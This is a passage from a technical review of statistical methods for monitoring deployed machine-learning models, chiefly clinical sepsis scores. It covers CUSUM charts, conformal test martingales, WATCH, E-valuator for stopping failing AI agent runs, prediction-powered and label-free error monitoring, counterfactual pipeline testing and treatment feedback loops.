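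The best evidence for alerts comes from trials that sent them to someone who could act on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. The hospital's software flagged patients at risk and also automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai trial described in the same review, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

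Evidence that faster responses save lives is weaker. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports on a five-hospital study of TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours. But the study did not randomise response times, so staff may have confirmed the alert sooner for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat.

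## Detecting a change across many cases with few false alarms

If a sepsis score's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, a monitoring team can detect the rise only by counting errors over many patients. These counts also vary by chance, so the team needs a rule for deciding when a rise is large enough, or has lasted long enough, to justify an alarm.

### Comparing a recent window with a reference window

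The simplest rule compares recent cases with cases from a period when the model worked well. Suppose a sepsis score raised alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients in a reference month (10%) and for 70 of 500 in the past week (14%). A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that if the true alert rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. A team that tests at the 5% level would raise an alarm.

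The same comparison works for inputs, such as the share of patients without a blood count, and for errors once the true labels arrive. A short recent window holds few cases, so chance affects the result more, but a long one dilutes a new change with older cases. If a problem began three days ago, more than half of a seven-day window still covers the time before it.

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. If the team runs a new, independent test every day for 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Overlapping windows make successive tests more alike, so the chance is lower, but still above 5%. Watching 30 charts on the same day also raises the chance of a false alarm.

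Repeatedly testing one sample as it grows causes the same problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated yes-or-no outcomes with a constant rate of 60% and computed a standard lower limit for the rate, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The limit was wrong 10% of the time when they checked each sample once. But when they checked repeatedly as each sample grew to 1,000 cases, the share of samples with at least one false alarm soon rose well above 10%.

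A team can compensate by making each test stricter. Dividing 5% by 30 tests gives a level of 0.17% per test, and the rise in alerts from 10% to 14% would no longer count as significant at that level. The team would also have to know in advance how many tests it will run, or keep making the level stricter for as long as the model is in service. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried such schedules and found them much more cautious than methods designed for continuous checking.

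### The CUSUM chart

A window test forgets yesterday's near miss. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician Ewan Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead. Its update rule is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and it raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. Here x_t is the latest measurement, for example the day's number of false alerts, expressed in standard deviations above its normal average. The allowance k is the amount of deviation that the chart tolerates each day, and h is the alarm threshold. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long good period does not hide a later decline.

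With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a week might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 7. A daily test with a limit of two standard deviations would have stayed quiet all week.

Both settings trade detection delay against false alarms. By a standard approximation for normally distributed data, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 340 days and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 8 days. Raising h to 5 increases the time between false alarms to about 940 days and the detection delay to about 10 days.

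Real data are less well behaved. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, tested CUSUM on 16 diseases with three runs each. Every run had 40 windows of data, with an artificial shift halfway through:

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Shifts detected | Median delay when detected | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 windows | 59 | 11 of 48 |
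| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 window | 27 | 5 of 48 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 windows | 11 | 3 of 48 |

Doubling the threshold removed four in five false alarms, but it also caused three shifts to be missed and delayed detection by about two windows. The delay figures exclude missed shifts, so they understate how much detection worsened. At the lowest threshold, 37 runs had no false alarms while the other 11 averaged more than five each, which suggests that this threshold suited some diseases much better than others.

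Choosing k well requires some idea of how large the change will be. Gomon and Nelissen (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warn that wrong settings can cause both false alarms and long delays. They developed a more general chart that estimates the size of the change from the data, for use with survival data such as how long artificial joints last. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) adds that the classic chart makes strong assumptions about how the data behave before and after a change, although usually nobody knows what the change will look like.

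The measure a team plots matters as much as the chart's settings. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses CUSUM charts to track how often a clinical model's positive and negative predictions are correct. It calls any chart naive if it ignores the treatment those predictions prompted.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal tests don't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. They build on conformal prediction, which the runway researchers used to put a margin around each detected runway. They start with a nonconformity score, a number that is larger when a case fits the model's prediction less well. For a model that predicts a quantity, the score is often the size of the error, |y − ŷ|. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a sepsis model gives a 10% risk to a patient who turns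 out to have sepsis, this score is 0.9.

The conformal p-value is the new case's rank among the scores so far:

p = (number of larger scores + u · number of equal scores) / n

The n scores include the new one, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 4 of 99 earlier patients had larger scores than the new patient, p lies between 0.04 and 0.05.

If nothing has changed, the new case is equally likely to take any rank, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for any model and any score, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same cases is equally likely. If the model gets worse, its errors grow and small p-values become common. A single small p-value is weak evidence of a change, since 5% of cases have a p-value below 0.05 even without one, so the monitor has to combine evidence across cases.

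### Betting on the p-values

Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes it on each new p-value. After each case, the wealth is multiplied by the betting function

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε = −1 is a bet on small p-values, ε = 1 is a bet on large ones, and ε = 0 is no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If all p-values are equally likely, the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the game is fair. A martingale is a process like this one, whose expected next value equals its current value, and a conformal test martingale is the gambler's wealth in a game on conformal p-values.

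If the model fails badly and every p-value is 0.05, the wealth grows 1.45-fold per case. It is 9.3 after six cases, 86 after 12 and 125 after 13, when it first exceeds 100. A milder failure takes longer to detect. If the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the wealth would typically take about 21 cases to reach 100.

Ville's inequality limits how often this can happen by chance. Without a change,

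P(wealth ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c

In a fair game without debts, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, because if the chance were higher, stopping at 100 would give an average wealth above 1. With an alarm threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the team checks after every patient for years. Daily tests at the 5% level had a 79% chance of a false alarm in the first month.

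The gambler does not know in advance whether p-values will become smaller or larger, so Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, divide the starting wealth equally among the three values of ε. After each case they take 1% of the wealth from each bet and share it equally among all three again, so money can move towards the winning bet.

### How quickly a martingale reacts

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on wine. They trained models to predict the quality ratings of 1,000 white wines and used another 1,000 white wines as the normal period. Then they switched to red wines, which the models predicted less accurately. The table gives the median number of red wines before the wealth passed 100, over 1,000 repetitions:

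| Model | Score y − ŷ | Score \|y − ŷ\| |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

The score that kept the sign of the error raised the alarm sooner with every model. With the slowest combination of model and score, at least a quarter of the repetitions produced no alarm in the whole run of red wines. The choice of score can therefore determine whether an alarm comes promptly or not at all, although Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm with both scores.

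The wealth also tends to shrink while nothing changes. P-values of 0.25 and 0.75 average 0.5, as expected when there is no change, but together they multiply the wealth by 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.94. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the typical wealth after a million cases without a change was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. At that rate, 10,000 such cases would reduce it to about 10⁻¹⁷. If it then grew 1.45-fold per case, it would need about 119 cases to reach 100, compared with 13 if it started from 1.

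To fix this, Vovk and colleagues measure how much the wealth has grown since its lowest point, which amounts to a CUSUM chart on the logarithm of the wealth. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since every earlier case. Both methods give up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and guarantee only that the first one comes after at least c cases on average, where c is the threshold. In simulations with c set to one million, the Shiryaev–Roberts alarms came after 1.1 million cases on average, but a quarter of them came before 320,000.

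A martingale also needs a normal period for comparison. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When the shift was present from the first case, the wealth did not grow, because every case looked like the ones before it. When only 100 normal cases preceded the shift, a small fraction of runs raised an alarm. For the same reason, wealth can stop growing some time after a change, once cases from after the change make up much of the comparison group. A hospital should therefore start the monitor with cases from the model's validation, so that if the model fails from its first day, its failures are not treated as normal.

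### WATCH: allowing for mild covariate shift

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any change in its scores, including an improvement. Suppose half of a sepsis model's past patients were young and half were old, and its errors are smaller for the young. The hospital then starts admitting only young patients. The model's error for a typical new patient is larger than its errors for about half of the past young patients but only 10% of the old ones. About 70% of all past errors are therefore larger than the new one, so the p-value is about 0.7. Bets on large p-values start to win, and the monitor eventually raises an alarm even though the predictions have become more accurate.

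Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, solve this by reweighting the past cases to resemble the new ones. The weight of each past case is

w(x) = (how common input x is now) / (how common it was before)

In practice, a classifier estimates the weights by learning to tell past inputs from new ones. The p-value then becomes the weighted share of past cases with larger errors. In the example, young patients get a weight of 2 and old patients a weight of 0, so p falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the bets stop winning.

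WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, using the distance from each new input to its nearest neighbour in the training data. When this one signals a change, the main martingale begins reweighting. Together, the two suggest a cause:

| Martingale on inputs | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No change detected |
| Signals a change | Quiet | Mild covariate shift, which reweighting can handle |
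| Signals a change | Raises an alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| Quiet | Raises an alarm | Concept shift |

Reweighting cannot handle an extreme covariate shift because too few past cases resemble the new ones. If a model trained on young adults is suddenly used on 90-year-olds, no weighting of the young adults' data will show what errors to expect.

The third diagnosis is the least certain. When covariate and concept shift occur together, as they did during COVID-19, both martingales may react, and the table would indicate a change in the inputs alone. A poor weighting method can produce the same pattern. In one simulation, a monitor that estimated the weights with logistic regression raised an alarm, while one that used a neural network adapted to the same shift.

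### What WATCH measured

Prinster and colleagues first tested WATCH on a harmless shift in data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health spending. After 500 of 3,000 test cases, they shifted the sample towards younger, better-educated people. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, but a standard martingale raised alarms. WATCH stayed below its alarm threshold on average, and its intervals became narrower and therefore more informative.

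They then made the shifts harmful by altering the labels, so that the same inputs had different correct answers. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm, over 200 repetitions, for methods with a false-alarm limit of 1%. The last column is a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often the right answer falls outside the interval:

| Dataset | WATCH | Standard martingale | Tracking interval errors |
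|---|---|---|---|
| Health spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was no faster than a standard martingale, so its advantage lies in avoiding needless alarms. It was more than three times as fast as a method that tracks interval errors. One likely reason is that the interval-error method records only whether each answer was inside the interval, while a martingale also uses the size of the error. The interval-error method is also designed to ignore changes that don't make interval errors more frequent. When Prinster and colleagues compared versions that control the average time between false alarms, the two methods were almost equally fast on two datasets. On bicycle rentals, WATCH took 156 cases to detect the change and the interval-error method took 154.

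Tests on corrupted images gave mixed results. In each pair, WATCH comes first and the standard martingale second:

| Images | Delay (cases) | Unnecessary alarms (average) | Missed alarms (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 156 / 285 | 7.3 / 25.4 | 2.9 / 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, mild corruption | 188 / 177 | 12.2 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 164 / 175 | – | 3.8 / 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, severe | 130 / 170 | – | 0.9 / 1.2 |

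WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms. It missed slightly more harmful shifts on the digits and under mild corruption, and slightly fewer under medium and severe corruption.

All these delays are measured in labelled cases, because the main martingale needs the right answer to compute an error. A hospital that confirms 30 outcomes a day would need about four days to collect 116 of them, on top of the days or weeks before the first label arrives. Only the martingale on inputs can respond immediately, but it can't show whether the predictions have got worse. Prinster and colleagues list tests in real healthcare settings as future work.

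### A missing assumption

The first four versions of the *WATCH* paper left out an assumption that the false-alarm guarantee needs. The guarantee relies on Ville's inequality, which requires a fair game, and the game is fair only if the p-values are independent when nothing has gone wrong. Prinster and colleagues had stated that weighted p-values always meet this requirement. In the fifth version they added a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows each new case to depend on which cases came before it but not on their order.

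Their counterexample has only three cases, each 0 or 1. The first two are coin flips. If they differ, the third always matches the second. If they are the same, the third is another coin flip. Each p-value on its own is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third falls below 1/3 with a probability of 11/24, or 46%, instead of 33%. A gambler who bets on the third p-value only then gains 8.3% on average, so the game is no longer fair and the limit on false alarms fails.

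The gap matters little in practice because the condition holds automatically for the hypothesis that WATCH tests, which treats cases as independent. The experiments are therefore still valid. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory, and also used it to help draft the counterexample.

Two other assumptions matter more in live use. First, the guarantee requires the estimated weights to be correct, and an error in them can cause an alarm. Second, the guarantee is exact only if the comparison group is large enough to represent the true distribution of errors. This is because WATCH saves computation by adding no new cases to that group once reweighting begins, so all later p-values share the same past cases and are not fully independent. With a few hundred past patients, the 1% false-alarm rate is better treated as approximate.

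Ordinary hospital routines can also break exchangeability. If a clinic sees older patients in the morning and younger ones in the afternoon, the order of the cases carries information even though the model is no worse. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling cases in batches before testing them, which removes such patterns but delays testing until each batch is full.

### E-valuator: testing the steps of an AI agent

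A sequential test can also follow a single task from step to step. AI agents based on language models carry out long series of actions, such as searches and calculations, and a second model, called a verifier, often scores each one. The scores alone do not determine when to stop an agent that is going wrong. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn them into a stopping rule with a limit on false alarms:

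1. Collect a few hundred finished runs, with the verifier's scores and a record of whether each final answer was right.
2. Use half of them to train a simple classifier for each step. From the scores so far, it estimates g, the chance that the run will succeed.
3. Convert g into a ratio M = (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π), where π is the share of all runs that succeed.
4. In the other half, find the highest M that each successful run reached, and set a threshold that few of them exceeded.
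5. In live use, flag a run as soon as its M passes the threshold.

M measures how many times more likely the scores are in failed runs than in successful ones. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. If the estimates were perfect, M would be a martingale for successful runs, and Ville's inequality would give the threshold. They are imperfect, so the fourth step sets the threshold from data.

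The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the threshold set from the calibration runs will let at most a fraction α of successful runs ever trigger an alarm, however many steps they take. The overall false-alarm rate is therefore at most α + δ. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, so an update to the agent or a new kind of task would require recalibration. The method does not limit missed failures, but a user can limit those instead by swapping the roles of success and failure.

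A strict limit on false alarms requires a lot of data. With the split between α and δ that Sadhuka and colleagues use, an overall limit of 10% requires at least 49 successful runs in the second half of the data, and a limit of 1% requires at least 765. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm. In the simulated robot tests, stopping a run was worthwhile only at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so a robot operator would need the 765 runs.

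Sadhuka and colleagues tested six sets of maths problems and factual questions with three agents. E-valuator kept to its limit in all of them. These are the results for one set of questions, HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated M with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
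| Verifier's scores with a threshold set from data | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A 40% limit on false alarms is far too loose for most high-risk uses, but both parts of the method helped. Setting the threshold from data kept false alarms below the limit, and combining the scores from all steps so far caught more than twice as many failures as using each score alone.

On a set of maths problems, stopping flagged runs saved 16% of the text the agent would have generated, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much and left about 48% solved. The other methods saved less than 2% at a similar accuracy. All the methods were limited by the verifiers, whose AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.70.

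### Harmless changes, and harmful ones that are small

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue against testing for change at all, because data change constantly and most teams only need to know when a change makes the model worse. They simulated two slow drifts in how common one class was. A rise from 10% to 45% did the classifier no significant harm, while a rise from 50% to 85% made it much less accurate. Conformal martingales behaved similarly in both cases, even though their scores depended on how well the classifier did. They raised alarms consistently only when the drift was abrupt.

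How severe a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits, shifting the digit within the image looked like the mildest change, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the classifier. Blurring the image or drawing a zigzag over it did less damage. They propose tracking the error rate itself and raising an alarm only when it has clearly risen by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points.

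A martingale based on prediction errors will not respond to a change in the inputs if the model still predicts well. In the wine test by Vovk and colleagues, its wealth grew fastest for the neural network, whose accuracy fell most. A martingale based on inputs alone detected the change sooner, after a median of 29 wines, but it would have done so even if the model had predicted red wines perfectly. An alarm from either martingale is a reason to investigate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, treats the choice between retraining, recalibrating and other responses as a separate decision.

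The opposite problem is a harmful change that barely moves the average. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, studies a test of whether new labels support a proposed correction to a model, and gives a formula for how long such a test takes when it bets on the right change:

cases needed ≈ ln(1/α) / γ

Here α is the limit on false alarms and γ is the average growth per case in the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. Suppose the gambler bets that wrong predictions have risen from 10% to 20% of cases. Each wrong prediction doubles the wealth, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the bet is right, γ is 0.2 · ln 2 + 0.8 · ln 0.89, or about 0.044. The alarm then takes about 104 cases with α at 1% and about 156 with α at 0.1%, so making the limit ten times stricter lengthens the delay by about half.

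Small changes take far more cases to detect. Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 50%, but only for 2% of patients. The overall rate rises from 10% to 10.8%, and by the same formula a test on all patients would need about 13,000 cases. A test on the affected group alone would need about nine cases, and the hospital would see roughly 450 patients before it had that many. The hospital rarely knows in advance which group to watch, but it can run a separate test on each of 50 groups and raise the alarm threshold from 100 to 5,000 to keep the overall false-alarm limit at 1%. If the affected group is one of the 50, its test would then need about 17 cases to raise an alarm, or about 830 patients across all groups.

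## Estimating the error rate when true answers are late, scarce or altered

A change-detection test can show that a model's error rate has risen, but a hospital deciding whether to switch off a sepsis score needs to know how high the rate now is. True labels would show this, but they may arrive weeks late, exist for only a few patients, or record what happened after the score had changed a patient's treatment.

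### Comparing live errors with the original error rate

When labels do arrive, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the error rate with two cautious limits. U is an upper limit on the model's original error rate, which they compute from a labelled sample collected before release. L is a lower limit on its average error rate in live use so far. They raise an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

with a tolerance of, say, five percentage points.

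The simplest way to obtain U is to add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality to the observed error rate:

margin = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the chance that the limit is too low. With 1,000 cases and a δ of 5%, the margin is √(3.0/2,000), or 0.039. If the model was wrong on 100 of the 1,000 cases, U is 13.9% and L has to pass 18.9% to trigger an alarm, so the error rate could almost double without triggering one. Hoeffding's margin is wide because it ignores how much the errors vary. Limits that account for this variation reduced the margin to about 0.025 in simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

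If the average live error never exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' chances of being wrong, however often the team checks. If each chance is 5%, the bound is 10%. L has to hold at every moment, and proving that it does takes the same kind of argument as Ville's inequality. The guarantee covers every kind of shift, including concept shift and slow drift. It requires independent cases, a bounded measure of error (such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one), and labelled cases that represent all live cases. If a hospital reviewed only the charts of patients whose families complained, L would apply only to those patients.

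The rule ignores changes that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas applied it to an image classifier that returned a set of possible labels meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm.

L describes the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good period hides a later decline. If the model in the example kept its 10% error rate for 1,000 live cases and then jumped to 20%, the running average would take about 8,000 more cases to pass 18.9%, even without any margin on L. A team can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every case and acting on the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee then weakens to an average of at least 1/δ cases before a false alarm, where δ is now each test's total false-alarm limit. A δ of 5% would allow a false alarm after only 20 cases on average, so the team would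 need a much smaller value.

Labels can arrive in late batches without invalidating the guarantee, but the alarm will be late too. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model that received 300 cases a day. When labels were instant, a detector designed to detect a fall in precision raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When labels were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

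### Letting a second model supply most of the labels

If a hospital can afford to check only a few cases, a second model can label the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the few true labels to correct the second model's bias. Call the share of cases on which the deployed model disagrees with the second model its apparent error. The estimate is then

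apparent error on unlabelled cases + true error on labelled cases − apparent error on labelled cases

Suppose the apparent error is 8% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, the apparent error is 7% but the true error is 12%, so the second model understates the deployed model's error by five percentage points. The corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 7) = 13%.

The correction removes the bias whatever the quality of the second model, but a poor model adds so much noise that little is gained. Suppose the figures come from 100 labelled and 1,500 unlabelled cases, and the second model misjudges seven of the 100, missing six of the 12 real errors and counting one right answer as wrong. The true labels alone would give an error rate with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Adding the second model reduces this to 2.7 points, about the same as using 146 true labels alone, which is a useful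 reduction in labelling but a small one for 1,500 extra cases.

Zhang and colleagues put this estimate into the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas and obtain the same kind of false-alarm guarantee. They call the guarantee assumption-free because it does not depend on how good the second model is, but it does require the labelled and unlabelled cases to be random samples from the same stream over the same period. If doctors choose which cases to check, or if the labelled cases are three months older than the unlabelled ones, the correction may be wrong for the unlabelled cases.

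In the experiments, each time step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. In one test, the researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to its images. The error passed the acceptable level at step 600. Monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800, and the prediction-powered version at about step 760. A method without labels raised no alarm. When the researchers used a different measure of error and replaced the second model with the deployed model's own confidence, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

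In another test, the monitor tracked a small language model that answered questions, and a second language model acted as the judge. The researchers switched to harder questions from step 200, and the error passed the acceptable level at step 280. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. The table gives the average alarm step with different judges. In the last column, the monitor weighted the judge's labels by how well they had tracked the true errors in the previous 60 steps.

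| Judge | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The strongest judge cut the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170. The weakest judge, with a fixed weight, barely shortened it. The researchers chose the harder questions because another mid-sized model got them wrong, so the weaker judges probably got many of them wrong too. A judge that shares the deployed model's mistakes will count wrong answers as right, and only the true labels can reveal this.

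These alarm times also depend on a loose limit on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues normally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising one, and a hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

### Monitoring without any labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the alarm rule for use when no live labels exist. Their method works as follows:

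1. Train a second model, the error estimator, to predict from each input how wrong the main model will be.
2. On labelled cases from before release, choose a cut-off above which a true error counts as high and a cut-off above which the estimator flags a case. At most 20% of the flagged cases may have a low error. Among the pairs of cut-offs that satisfy this, choose the pair that catches the largest share of the high errors.
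3. In live use, track the share of cases that the estimator flags.
4. Raise an alarm when this share, after subtracting the original share of false flags and a statistical margin, is clearly higher than it was before release.

The estimator only has to rank cases roughly. In tests on four datasets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in error but still caught 40% to 90% of the high-error cases.

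The method's false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags never become more common, on average, than they were before release. Suppose the estimator flagged 10 in 100 cases before release, eight of them correctly, and now flags 18 in 100. If false flags are still no more than two in 100 cases, at least 16 in 100 cases have a high error, twice as many as the estimator correctly flagged before release. But if the hospital has begun to admit patients whom the estimator tends to flag but the main model handles well, all eight extra flags could be false. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in their experiments, but a team without live labels can't check whether it holds for its own model.

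They also tested the method on US census data. They trained a model for each state in 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on the other states and on data up to 2018. The method detected 48% of the shifts that made a model worse, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, it raised an alarm about 430 cases after the shift. Averaging the estimated errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. An alarm from the flag-based method is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but the lack of an alarm is little evidence that the model still works well, because the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts.

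No method that uses only inputs and outputs can detect a pure concept shift. After the switch from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, for example, an error estimator would have flagged the same patients as before. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, confirmed this on about 590,000 payment transactions with simulated changes. A combination of label-free signals detected every change that affected the inputs but none that left them unchanged. This limit matters in fraud detection, where criminals make their transactions look normal.

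A popular shortcut is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a calibrated classifier is 90% confident on average, about 90% of its answers should be right. The method works only while calibration holds. If real accuracy drops to 75% while confidence stays at 90%, the estimate will still be 90%. Solozobov warns that such estimates tend to be too favourable during a concept shift. Hospital data also suggest that calibration can fail early, since it fell before AUROC in two of the four systems that Kopanitsa followed.

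### Separating a changed population from a broken data pipeline

Counterfactual model testing uses more information than the inputs alone. It reproduces the observed changes in old labelled data and measures how the model performs on the altered data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues developed it in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) because the same change in the inputs can have two causes that need different responses.

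The main example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will fail to renew. If recorded listening drops, users may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a database join may have failed, so that the system records zero activity for people who listen every day. In a hospital, a rise in missing blood counts could likewise mean that doctors are ordering fewer tests or the link to the laboratory is broken.

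Existing methods assume one cause or the other. Importance weighting treats the change as a change in the population. Optimal transport, as used here, treats it as a change in recording: it pairs each new case with a similar old one and copies the old label. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's real F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

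| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, it did worse than assuming that nothing had happened. Both methods also did worse when the two causes occurred together.

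Counterfactual testing handles both causes at once:

1. Find out from the logs what has changed in the pipeline, for example how many joins failed or how old the activity data were.
2. Reproduce those faults on the old labelled cases, for instance by setting activity to zero for the same share of users.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only variables that the faults did not affect.
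4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels.

Repeating the test with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would help. On the subscription data with missing values, the method's F1 estimates were off by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. Across 12 other public datasets with missing values, the average errors were 0.026, 0.040 and 0.048, respectively. The method was usually the most accurate, though not for every dataset and measure.

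Leest and colleagues also followed the subscription model for 12 weeks, with five simulated faults and labels that took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the most conspicuous fault was a join with user profiles that was failing for a large share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. A wrong list of payment types was doing more damage. In week 9, the test correctly ranked a currency error as the most valuable repair. Without reweighting, the same test estimated that fixing this error would make the model slightly worse.

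In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply but the estimate did not. The share of users who left had nearly doubled since the week before, and the researchers could not establish why. The method assumes that cases which match on the unaffected variables have the same mix of other features and outcomes as before, and that the old data include cases like the new ones. It also assumes that the team has found the pipeline faults and can reproduce them. The researchers knew the faults in these experiments because they had introduced them. When they hid some, the estimates became less accurate, though they were still more accurate on average than estimates made without reproducing any faults. Nobody has yet tested the method on faults in a working service.

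### When the prediction changes the answer

A true label can arrive promptly and still mislead if the prediction led to treatment. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, each with a 40% risk of septic shock if untreated. Without treatment, 40 would go into shock, so the alerts would be right 40% of the time. If staff treat all 100 and treatment halves the risk, only 20 go into shock, and the alerts look right only 20% of the time, even though the model predicted each patient's untreated risk correctly.

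The size of the distortion depends on how many flagged patients the staff treat. If they treated only half, 30 would go into shock. As doctors came to trust the alerts, the apparent success rate would fall from 40% to 20%, even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, note that predictions of low risk can also look more accurate than they are. If doctors treat everyone who seems to be in danger, the untreated patients are mostly those with the lowest risk, and few of them have a bad outcome.

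A prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The label then matches the prediction even if the prediction was wrong, so counting errors will not reveal the mistake.

To correct for either effect, a hospital needs to know who was treated, which a log of alerts doesn't reliably show. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) explains that clinicians may modify a recommendation, and that a treatment they have decided on may never take place. A hospital may also be unsure whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing this by intervening on a set of cases, which gives a yes-or-no answer. A team can repeat the test periodically, since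 staff may start to rely on a model they ignored at first.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

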